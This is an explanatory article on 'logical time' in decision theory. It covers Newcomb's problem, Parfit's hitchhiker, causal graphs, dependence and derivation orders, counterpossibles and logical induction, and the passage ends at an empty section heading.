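# Logical time: placing an agent's decision before or after predictions of it

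## Newcomb's problem and two meanings of "before"

Logical time is any proposed order that puts one fact or computation before another because the second depends on the first or takes more work to derive, regardless of when each occurs by the clock. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Its main developers are Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted a sense of "before" in which an agent's decision can precede a forecast of it, even if the forecaster finished hours earlier. The motivation for this comes mostly from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

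### The puzzle and the two arguments

According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent stands before a small transparent box holding $1,000 and a big opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the big box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, put the million in the big box if and only if it forecast one-boxing, and left. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), such forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

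| | Big box full | Big box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing averages the payoffs across each row. An agent who takes only the big box has a 99% chance of finding it full, for an average of $990,000. An agent who takes both has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an average of $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

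The case for two-boxing is that the big box is already either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In either case, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the big one.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Newcomb would have taken one box. Neal (2026) says in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause and recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, recommends taking one.

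### With both boxes transparent

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the big box is transparent too, so before choosing, the agent sees whether the predictor filled it. The predictor fills the big box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

The words "on seeing it full" matter because the agent's choice can now depend on whether the box is full. The predictor therefore has to forecast part of a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to each thing the agent might observe. There are four policies, and if the forecast is correct, their outcomes are as follows.

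| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box | Take only the big box | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take only the big box | Take both | Fills it | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take only the big box | Leaves it empty | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |

Suppose the rule were "fill the box if the agent will end up one-boxing". As Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out, the predictor could not follow this rule with the contrary agent in the third row. If the predictor fills the box, this agent takes both, so the box should have been empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, so it should have been full. The agent in the second row would cause a milder problem, since its choice would fit the rule whether the predictor filled the box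 or left it empty. The conditional rule gives a single answer for each policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the most common view here is to take both boxes, since the million is in plain sight. They still recommend leaving the $1,000, because agents who would take both boxes on seeing the million will nearly always see an empty box instead.

### What the clock leaves out

In clock time, the prediction comes before the decision. In Neal's version, the predictor examines the participant, makes its forecast and fills the boxes. The participant enters a deliberation room only after this, with paper, pencil and ample time. Neal insists on the ample time because if all the thinking took place before the forecast, it might causally influence the forecast, and the two arguments would no longer conflict.

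But the content of the forecast depends on how the agent decides. Suppose the agent is deterministic and the predictor has a perfect model of it. If the agent's reasoning had led to the other choice, the model's would have too, and the predictor would have filled the boxes differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them, and it doesn't matter which runs first. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, each output "subjunctively depends" on the function that both calculators compute. If the predictor's model is imperfect, the link between decision and prediction is weaker but still exists.

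Correlation with a decision is not enough to make something depend on that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor with an imaginary lesion that makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. Smoking and cancer are then correlated, but the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, and nobody would say the cancer depends on the decision to smoke.

A two-boxer can accept most of this and call it an ordinary common cause, since the state of the agent's brain on examination day produced both the forecast and the later act. The useful distinction is between the bodily act and the agent's disposition, meaning how the agent would choose. Wolfgang Spohn even holds that the decision itself predates the forecast, because deliberation only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal objects that people do reconsider, and sometimes reach a quite different conclusion from the one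 they started with.

That objection counts against the idea that the agent already has a settled opinion. It has less force against the disposition, which includes any reconsidering the agent would do. The disposition is also hard to date. We could date the making of the calculator's circuits, but it would be strange to ask on what day 6288 + 1048 came to equal 7336. If the forecast is about a fact of that sort, "before" may need a meaning other than earlier in time.

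### Agents that are part of the world

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, calls Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person has faced or will face. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to take it more seriously: most formal theories of choice start from an unrealistic picture of the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei is outside the game, acts on it only through a controller, and sees it only on a screen. He can hold all of it in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to steer, which makes her an embedded agent. They list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts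 as everything else.

An environment larger than Emmy can contain a copy of her, or something that closely resembles her. If she can think about herself as one more object, other reasoners nearby can think about her in the same way, which makes prediction possible. Demski and Garrabrant call choices "Newcomblike problems" when some other part of the environment behaves like the agent, whether it is a near-copy or a good enough model.

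How ordinary such prediction is depends on the agent and the accuracy required. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that humans rarely meet exact copies or oracular predictors of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or weights. Neal argues that a predictor using present-day statistics could predict humans well enough to make the two arguments conflict, and that one should then take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction, in Neal's view, would require simulating the person's thoughts. In that case Neal recommends taking one box, because participants could not tell whether they were real or simulated.

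### Causal graphs

Researchers usually draw such situations as graphs. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, such as "which boxes the agent takes". An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls X a parent of Y. If following the arrows leads from X to Y, X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a descendant of X. A path that follows the arrows from a variable back to itself is a cycle, and a directed acyclic graph is one without cycles.

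A Bayesian network adds probabilities to such a graph. Each variable gets a probability for each of its values given the values of its parents, and multiplying these together yields the probability of any complete state of affairs. For Newcomb's problem, let D be the disposition, P the prediction and A the act, with arrows D → P and D → A. Then

Pr(D, P, A) = Pr(D) × Pr(P | D) × Pr(A | D).

Here the prediction and the act match because they share a parent, and neither is an ancestor of the other. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar graph, with the agent's "predisposition" as the extra node. They also draw a graph without that node, in which an arrow runs directly from the decision to the prediction. That arrow represents only an association. An arrow from the prediction to the decision would not be causal either, because changing the prediction would not change the decision.

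Wolpert and Benford build their analysis on the fact that probabilities alone can't determine which way an arrow points between two variables. If y is the choice and g is the prediction, the same joint distribution splits as P(g | y)P(y), with the choice as parent, or as P(y | g)P(g), with the prediction as parent. In their reading, the one-boxer plays a game in which the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g | y). The two-boxer plays a game in which the agent sets P(y | g), making it the same for every g, and the predictor sets P(g). They prove that nobody can play both games at once, and add that the paradox is unchanged if the "prediction" happens after the choice.

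Neal objects, with some justification, that the second game discards the predictor's skill, which is essential to the problem, and that a two-boxer can believe the prediction correlates with the choice without causally depending on it. This objection weakens the claim to have resolved the paradox, but it doesn't affect the simpler fact that the joint distribution of two variables doesn't specify which came first.

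The formal definition of a causal graph makes no reference to time, as *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) notes. Reading the arrows as running from earlier to later requires a further principle, that causes precede effects. The paper accepts this principle and uses it to explain why a causal graph should have no cycles. Suppose someone takes aspirin at noon, which affects their headache at one, which affects whether they take aspirin at two. Every arrow points forward in time if each variable is dated, but merging the two doses into a single "aspirin" variable creates a cycle. Dating the variables doesn't rule out cycles when the arrows stand for some other kind of dependence, and Garrabrant has complained that time in Newcomb-like problems comes out "loopy".

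### Partitions

Another way to represent variables begins with possible worlds. A partition divides a set of worlds into non-overlapping parts that together cover the whole set. Each partition corresponds to a question, and each part to one of its possible answers.

Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor has four worlds:

- World 0: the big box is full and the agent takes only that box.
- World 1: the big box is full and the agent takes both.
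- World 2: the big box is empty and the agent takes only that box.
- World 3: the big box is empty and the agent takes both.

"Is the big box full?" is the partition {{0, 1}, {2, 3}}. "What does the agent take?" is {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}. "Was the predictor right?" is {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}. "How much money does the agent get?" is {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}}, because all four payoffs differ.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines X as finer than Y, and Y as coarser than X, when any two worlds in the same part of X are also in the same part of Y. Anyone who knows the answer to X can then work out the answer to Y. The money partition is finer than the other three. For example, if the agent got $1,001,000, the box must have been full, the agent must have taken both boxes, and the predictor must have been wrong. Neither the filling partition nor the choice partition is finer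 than the other, since knowing one answer isn't enough to work out the other.

A perfect predictor would rule out worlds 1 and 2. On the two that remain, the filling and the choice are the same partition, {{0}, {3}}, and a partition cannot come before itself. Using partitions to put the decision first would therefore require some further distinction.

### Three candidate orders

"Before" can now mean three different things. In physical time, X is before Y when X happens earlier by the clock. In the dependence order, X is before Y when Y's value depends on X's. In the derivation order, X is before Y when X takes less work to prove or compute than Y.

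The derivation order comes from *Logical Time* (Demski, 2018). Demski imagines a theorem prover working through every theorem in some sequence, such as by length of proof, and treats a fact's place in that sequence as its time. Demski calls logical time an informal concept and warns readers not to take it too seriously.

The three orders rank the calculators' outputs differently. If one calculator adds 6288 and 1048 on Monday and an identical one does so on Tuesday, Monday's output comes first by the clock. In the dependence order, neither output precedes the other, though the sum precedes both. In the derivation order, the outputs tie because both calculators do the same work.

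In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes before the decision in clock time. In the dependence order, the agent's disposition comes before the prediction, at least for anyone who grants that the prediction depends on it. The derivation order varies with the predictor's method. If the predictor runs a full copy of the agent, it does at least as much work as the agent, so its prediction comes no earlier than the decision. If it uses a rule of thumb that takes less work, its prediction comes first.

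The transparent version also requires separating how the agent would respond to a full box from the physical act of choosing. The forecast depends on how the agent would respond, so that response comes before the forecast in the dependence order. The physical act comes after the forecast, because the agent looks at the boxes before reaching.

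## Logical time as an order of dependence

In 2018 Garrabrant defined the dependence order from the standpoint of one agent. Suppose the world is a Bayesian network and the agent is one of its nodes. Another node is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from it to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to it. If no path leads either way, the two are "space-like separated". In relativity theory, this phrase describes two events too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time. Observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which of two such events came first.

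On Garrabrant's account, the agent observes its past and controls its future. Someone working out the value of every node could evaluate those that are space-like separated from the agent either before or after it, because neither result changes the other. "Control" means only that a node's value varies with the agent's, even if the agent would prefer that it didn't.

Logical time doesn't depend on when events happen. A storm last week on the other side of the world is not in a person's logical past unless it makes some difference to the algorithm they run or to what they observe. Likewise, an event is in their logical future only if a path of dependence leads from them to it. By Garrabrant's definition, the date on which the Sun will engulf the Earth isn't in the logical future of anyone alive, because there is no such path. A critic of Garrabrant's post had objected that most of the future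 doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and gave that date as an example.

### Beliefs about the past and the future

Garrabrant used the definition to argue that Bayesian probability suits only space-like separated facts. He reasoned that an agent already knows its past, so it needs no probabilities there. The usual defence of Bayesian reasoning is that an agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability could switch to others that would predict better in every possible world. This defence fails for the agent's future because it assumes that switching doesn't change the worlds.

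His counterexample is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." The sentence is true if the agent assigns it less than 1/2 and false otherwise. Suppose the agent's penalty is the squared distance between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. At a probability of 1/2, the sentence is false and the penalty is 1/4. With an ordinary false sentence, the agent could eliminate the penalty by lowering its probability to 0. Here, any lower probability p makes the sentence true and raises the penalty to (1 − p)², which is 1 when p is 0. So the agent does best by staying at 1/2, even though it can work out that the sentence is false.

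The claim about the past was harder to defend. One commenter pointed out that if people knew their past, nobody would need detectives or historians, and added the case of a coin that someone flips in front of an onlooker and covers before it lands. The coin is consistent with the definition because its hidden face has made no difference to the onlooker, so it is space-like separated from them, however recently it landed. The detective is a harder case. The killer's identity affects the clues and the clues affect the detective's reasoning, so there is a path from the killer's identity to that reasoning, yet the detective is unsure who the killer is.

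Garrabrant conceded the point with another example. A coin has a randomly chosen bias, someone flips it many times, and the agent sees some of the flips. The bias is an ancestor of those flips and therefore of the agent, but the agent doesn't know the bias. If every bias was equally likely at the start and the agent has seen seven heads in ten flips, Bayes's rule gives an estimate of 2/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. This calculation is valid because the bias stays the same whatever the agent believes.

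It seems better, then, to keep the definition by paths and drop the idea that an agent observes everything in its past. Garrabrant's argument still applies to the agent's future, where a fact can depend on the belief about it. The critic thought that Bayesian theory could handle even this case if the reasoner includes the agent in the model.

### A chess game and a ride out of the desert

Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games Are Iterated Games* (2018) traces the name "logical time" to a conference call he had with Daniel Demski, Alex Mennan and perhaps two others. He no longer remembers who said it first. When a reader suggested "functional time" instead, he preferred "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any system for proving them has to prove some before others.

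Demski's first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that it loses, and moves something else. The imagined game never takes place on the board, so its moves have no clock times. But the real move depends on how the imagined game ends, so the real game is logically later.

In Garrabrant's terms, the imagined loss is in the player's past, but only because the player examined that line of play. The line would lose even if nobody had examined it, and for a player who never thought of the bishop, it would be space-like separated from the move.

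The second example is Parfit's hitchhiker, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone is dying in the desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if they will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this but is very good at detecting lies. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. Yet a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay, and knows it, will probably never get there. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the big box full, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

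In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for research on facial expressions. Ekman judges the hitchhiker's face from his experience with other people. This works because the hitchhiker's computation resembles theirs. Demski attributes the resemblance to a logical fact, much earlier in logical time, that governs how expressions correlate with behaviour.

A comment under Demski's post, by the user dranorter, gives the version of the hitchhiker problem that first motivated the term. Ekman has already noticed the lie, and the hitchhiker wants a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, because the same person had to lie a moment ago. The hitchhiker has to show that something has changed, namely that some logical time has passed. In an imagined first round, a hitchhiker got the ride and didn't pay. In a second round, Ekman had learned from the first, and the hitchhiker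 died. The hitchhiker now in the desert must convince Ekman that they have learned from both rounds and won't change their mind after thinking it over in the car. The hitchhiker wants to seem already past the decision to pay, even though by the clock it still lies ahead.

dranorter also saw a difficulty. The signal works easily only if both parties imagine the same rounds, and they may have no reason to. That makes "later" in this story a good deal less definite than "later" in a graph, where anyone can check whether a path exists.

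Demski calls logical time an intuition pump. He is not interested in defining it formally, except through logical causality, meaning an account of which logical facts depend on which. In his view, a picture of logical time is just a picture of logical causality, and the notion of time "adds nothing, formally".

### The arrows in Newcomb's problem

The graph of disposition, prediction and act already has nearly the right shape for Newcomb's problem. In place of the disposition, Yudkowsky and Soares put a mathematical object, the output of the function that the agent's decision procedure computes. Call this output F, the prediction P, the contents of the big box B, the act A and the payoff V. The arrows are then:

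- F → P → B → V
- F → A → V

An agent can use such a graph by intervening on it, which means setting one variable to a chosen value and recalculating only its descendants. The same graph yields both of the traditional arguments, depending on which variable the agent sets. If the agent sets A, P and B stay the same, so taking both boxes earns more. Taking only the big box earns more if the agent sets F, because that changes the prediction along with the act.

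Garrabrant's classes shift in the same way, depending on which node counts as the agent.

| Node | If the agent is the act A | If the agent is the function's output F |
|---|---|---|
| Function's output | Past | The agent |
| Prediction | Space-like separated | Future |
| Contents of the big box | Space-like separated | Future |
| Act | The agent | Future |
| Payoff | Future | Future |

A two-boxer can accept every arrow in the dependence graph and still say that people choose their acts but not what a function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that agents may have no say in which decision procedure they implement, but find it much less plausible that agents have no say in the action it outputs.

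With transparent boxes, the function has a separate output for each thing the agent might see. The path runs from the output for a full box through the prediction and the contents to the act, without looping back. After seeing a full box, an agent following functional decision theory intervenes on the output for "full" and doesn't hold the prediction fixed just because it sees the money.

All this assumes an arrow from F to P, and whether there is one depends on how the predictor works. Neal objects that a predictor who only sorts people into categories has no model of any individual's decision procedure. Ekman is a borderline case, and could be equally accurate with or without the arrow. If the reasoning that will settle whether the hitchhiker pays also shapes the hitchhiker's face, the decision function is an ancestor of Ekman's verdict. If the face only shows some inborn trait that tends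 to go with honesty, the trait is like the smoking lesion, and deciding to pay has no effect on the verdict.

### Arrows between facts that could not have been otherwise

We can test an arrow from X to Y in an ordinary causal graph by changing X, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether Y changes. We can't do this to F, because a function returns the same output for the same input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is always 7336. Asking what would have happened if F had returned the other choice therefore supposes something impossible. Philosophers call such a question a counterpossible.

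Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Their theory takes the graph, including its arrows, as an input, and they describe finding the graph from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem in the area. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used some other function, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty. The predictor forecasts the function that the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one, which again requires an impossible supposition.

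*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) offers at least a reason to include a node for the mathematical fact. It describes two calculators working on the same problem, one Mayan and one Chinese, from civilizations with no contact for thousands of years. An observer knows the physical state of each calculator but hasn't done the calculation. In a graph with only physical nodes, the two outputs are independent once the observer knows the states. But the observer should still expect the outputs to agree, and seeing one would reveal the other. The paper therefore gives all physical runs of the same computation a single parent, which represents the abstract fact.

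This justifies the node for an observer who hasn't done the sum, but it adds no information for one who can work out each output from the calculator's state. So the arrow may reflect what the observer hasn't yet calculated. Showing that the calculators themselves depend on anything abstract would take a further argument.

Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, gives an exact definition of dependence that covers mathematical facts. In a causal model, an equation determines each variable's value from the values of others. Y depends on X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing X changes Y. Halpern allows "impossible" models so that X can take a different value even when X is a theorem. An agent can entertain these models because it hasn't worked out that they are inconsistent.

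One of Halpern's examples is the fact that 4373 is the sum of two squares. Fermat's two-squares theorem says that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Since 4373 is prime and equals 4 × 1093 + 1, a model can have arrows from those two facts to the conclusion. But someone can also prove it by giving the squares, 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373, and a model of that proof would have no arrow from primality. Halpern says that the equations can encode the steps of a proof, and that one model can hold several proofs. This is useful for comparing explanations but awkward for ordering facts, because whether primality comes "before" the conclusion varies with the proof, so the dependence order starts to look like a derivation order.

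Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, concentrate on how to imagine the impossible case. Their main example is the North American cicadas whose life cycles last 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, which helps the insects avoid predators that appear at regular intervals. A 14-year cicada would meet predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, whereas a 13-year cicada meets only those on cycles of 1 or 13 years.

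They want to count it as true that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. They change that one fact about 13 and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as possible without contradiction. In this case, they replace multiplication with a function that matches it everywhere except that 2 and 6 give 13. They also hold fixed the link between numbers and years of life. A 13-year span then divides into two-year and six-year stretches, so the cicadas run into more predators and the cycle loses its advantage.

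One has to drop the other links between numbers and the physical world. If the altered arithmetic also changed the law of gravity, for example, there might be no galaxies and no cicadas. Baron and colleagues openly decline to justify keeping one link and dropping the rest. They assume the statement about cicadas is true and ask what one must hold fixed to get that result.

Newcomb's problem doesn't allow that assumption. Someone who imagines their decision function returning "both boxes" has to decide whether to keep its link to the predictor's model. If they keep it, the prediction changes along with the act; otherwise only the act changes. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to keep it, so the method can express the arrow from F to P but can't justify it.

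Two further objections to the cicada argument apply to Newcomb's problem. According to *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, changing a number's factors changes the structure of the numbers, so a counterfactual that supposes different factors is no longer about the natural numbers. Similarly, a function that returned the other choice would arguably be a different function, which the predictor never forecast. Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, argues that the mathematics in such explanations reveals that physical facts share a dependence on other physical facts. This view favours the two-boxer's graph, in which the act and the prediction both depend on the state of the agent's brain on examination day.

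Even if someone had a complete theory of counterpossibles, its arrows might not form an order. Garrabrant made this precise for arithmetic in an earlier post, *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*. Let C(φ) be the set of all sentences that would be true if φ were true, according to that theory. Garrabrant proved that C fits some directed acyclic graph exactly when it has no "nontrivial cycle", a ring of sentences in which each would be true if the one before it were, but which do not all lead to the same world.

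For instance, suppose that a different choice would have meant a different forecast, and a different forecast would have meant a different choice. This causes no problem if the two suppositions have the same other consequences. But if a different forecast would also have meant an error in the predictor's notes, and a different choice would not, no acyclic graph can represent both dependences.

By the theorem, there is no nontrivial cycle exactly when C always picks the best world under some ranking. A commenter on the post noticed that this ranking can be read in terms of time, as how late each world first diverges from the real one. Garrabrant left open whether the correct counterfactuals contain a nontrivial cycle. If they do, no dependence order of this kind exists over all of arithmetic, though one might still exist over the few facts that matter in a given decision.

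### Agents without a single timeline

John Wentworth reaches a similar kind of order from distributed computing, where many processes run at once. In his example in *Against Time in Agent Models*, two processes share a database and a cache, which is meant to hold a copy of the latest value. The first process changes a database field from "foo" to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. The second reads the field and writes what it read to the cache. If the second reads "foo" before the change but writes to the cache last, the cache ends up with "foo" while the database holds "bar".

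The two processes, A and B, each have a fixed sequence of steps, but nothing fixes how the sequences interleave. Wentworth proves that no single timeline can represent this. A's first step is neither before nor after B's first step, so a timeline would have to put them at the same moment. A's last step is also neither before nor after B's first step, so it would have to go at that moment too. But A's last step comes after its first, so the two can't share a moment. A directed acyclic graph can represent the processes because it can leave some pairs of steps unordered.

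One commenter objected that a causal model doesn't capture the example either, since each variable in such a model depends only on its parents and independent noise, and here the result depends on timing. The commenter later conceded that this might be a misreading. A graph could include a variable recording which step happened first, though Wentworth doesn't explain how to build such a graph.

Wentworth recommends modelling an agent and its environment as one large graph of local computations and calling a chunk of that graph the agent. Pairs of computations where neither depends on the other correspond to Garrabrant's space-like separated nodes. Garrabrant treats the agent as a single node, but a chunk fits the chess example better. The player decides to examine the bishop move, follows the imagined game, and then picks a real move. The imagined game is therefore in the future of one part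 of the player and in the past of another. If the whole player were one node, the graph would contain a cycle.

However, this graph doesn't put the decision before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Its nodes are computations that take place somewhere, so the predictor's simulation and the agent's later deliberation are separate nodes. Both descend from the state of the agent's brain on examination day, and neither leads to the other. The graph has a path from the decision to the prediction only if we also give both nodes a common parent and identify the agent's decision with that parent, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

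## Logical time as an order of proof or computation

Whoever draws a dependence graph has to decide where the arrows go. Demski's toy model doesn't require this judgment, because the axioms, the rules of inference and a measure of proof length determine the order in which its theorem prover lists theorems. An agent could use this order to make a decision by holding fixed everything before its own choice and working out how everything after it would differ with each option.

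### A short proof about a long deliberation

Suppose an agent deliberates for 1,000,000 steps and then takes only the big box. A predictor, reasoning from the agent's axioms plus some stronger ones, proves in 1,000 steps that the agent will take only the big box, so it fills the box. The prediction therefore comes before the decision in the derivation order.

The dependence order puts the decision first because the predictor's proof is about the function the agent computes. If that function returned "both boxes", the predictor would have proved that instead. So the two versions of logical time order the decision and the prediction differently in Newcomb's problem.

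The example depends on the stronger axioms. If the predictor and the agent shared a logic, a 1,000-step proof that the agent takes one box would also be a 1,000-step proof of the decision, so the decision would move up the list to the same position as the prediction. The only way to give them different positions would be to date the decision by the steps the agent itself takes, regardless of the length of its shortest proof.

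*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) shows how extra axioms can shorten a proof. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in PA is true. The example is a program that returns 1 or 2 and has a short ZFC proof that it finishes within N steps. The direct way to prove its answer in PA is to write out the whole run. But ZFC has a proof, only about log N long, that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. One direction holds because PA is sound, and the other because a finished run could always be written out in PA, though the ZFC proof doesn't have to include it. This equivalence doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but together with a description of how the agent decides, it can settle what a very long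 search will conclude.

A fact's date also depends on the unit of length. A commenter on the same post pointed out that a proof which follows a program step by step has to record the contents of the program's memory at every step, so it can need far more symbols than steps. Suppose one program runs for 1,000 steps and adds one symbol to its memory at each. Recording this takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 symbols. Another program runs for 5,000 steps but uses only ten symbols of memory, so recording it takes 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 symbols. The first program's result comes earlier if we count steps and later if we count symbols. The dependence order doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether there is a path between two nodes.

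### Length and strength

Demski describes the toy model as having two dimensions of logical time, proof length and logical strength. In his version, the agent can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether a proof of any length exists. The agent is therefore later in proof length, while the predictor is later in logical strength because it has the stronger logic. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* works through cases of this kind.

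In the example above, the agent can trace the predictor's 1,000 steps in its own logic and prove that the predictor will fill the box. It can't prove that the forecast will be right, because that would require vouching for axioms it doesn't have. So the forecast looks to the agent like an early fact that doesn't depend on its choice. Anyone who accepts the stronger axioms can see that the forecast follows the choice, and that agents who act as if they controlled the predictor would do better.

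### Logical induction

Demski thinks that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, merges the two dimensions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) why ordinary probability theory can't do this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, simply because the conclusion is true. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

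Their method treats each statement as a stock worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. If the reasoner kept pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents after the theorem came out, a trader could buy a share every day for 50 cents, collect $1, and profit without limit.

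A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit its prices. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

According to Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, logical inductors can learn to trust theorems before the deductive process that supplies their proofs reaches them. Suppose a sequence of theorems is easy to write down but hard to prove. The first takes 1 day to prove, the second 10, the third 100, and so on, so the tenth takes a billion days. From some point in the sequence onwards, a logical inductor still gives the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n. If it kept underpricing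 such theorems, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the others.

A logical inductor can also learn to trust a logic stronger than its own. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts from PA will eventually assign probability near 1 to the claim that ZFC proves no contradiction in fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. This is enough to trust ZFC about what a program returns. If ZFC proved that an agent takes one box when it really takes both, writing out the agent's run would give a proof of the real result, and the two proofs together would give a contradiction. With enough computing time, the inductor can therefore match the stronger logic's predictions. Demski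 concludes that computation time and logical strength are "more or less the same".

The merger covers only particular finite computations, not general claims about them. A logical inductor that starts from PA never becomes certain that ZFC, or even PA, has no contradiction of any length. The merger also happens only eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how long the inductor may take to learn a pattern, and they describe their algorithm as impractical. Their theorems therefore give no guarantee about a single near-term encounter between an agent and a predictor.

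Merging the dimensions also makes a fact's date depend on the level of confidence required. A proof appears on a single day, but a probability might pass 0.9 on day 40 and 0.99 on day 700. "Before" then means something like "reliably forecast with less computation", and how much less depends on how reliable the forecast has to be.

### What an early predictor gives up

Demski says that even with only one dimension left, an early predictor can forecast a later agent accurately. Once an agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, inductors that have run for much less time can learn the pattern.

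Demski argues, however, that any forecast that relies on something other than running the agent's computation might fail. An early inductor is still learning, and a stronger logic might turn out to be inconsistent, a danger people forget because they are used to adding axioms safely. The later agent therefore always adds a little information, even when the forecast is very reliable, and Demski takes this to break the loop.

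A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent for all 1,000,000 steps makes no errors, and the agent's own run adds no information. But this predictor isn't early, because it first has to do all of the agent's computation. The two orders agree about exact copies but can disagree about shortcuts, which are the subject of Demski's argument.

Some shortcuts carry no risk of error, though. For example, an agent might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one at a time, and take only the big box if the total is even. A predictor can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 500,500 in three operations instead of 999. Its prediction of this agent will always be right unless the proof of the formula is unsound, which few people worry about.

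Demski could reply that the decision should be placed at three operations, since deriving it takes only three. The prediction would then come at the same time as the decision, not before it. But the decision's date would then have little to do with when the agent finishes deliberating. It seems better to limit the accuracy argument to forecasts that a predictor has learned from patterns, which carry a real risk of error.

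A firmer limit on early predictors is that none can correctly forecast every agent that has time to run it. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes an agent that simulates the predictor and does the opposite of what it forecasts. The philosopher Jenann Ismael discusses similar "counter predictive" algorithms in *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael, 2024), along with election forecasts that affect how people vote. Ismael argues that in these cases the fact being forecast can't be held stable independently of the forecast. Nesov points out that a predictor can avoid a wrong forecast by announcing only what it has proved, since it might then find no proof about the contrary agent and make no forecast.

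### When the agent can compute the forecast

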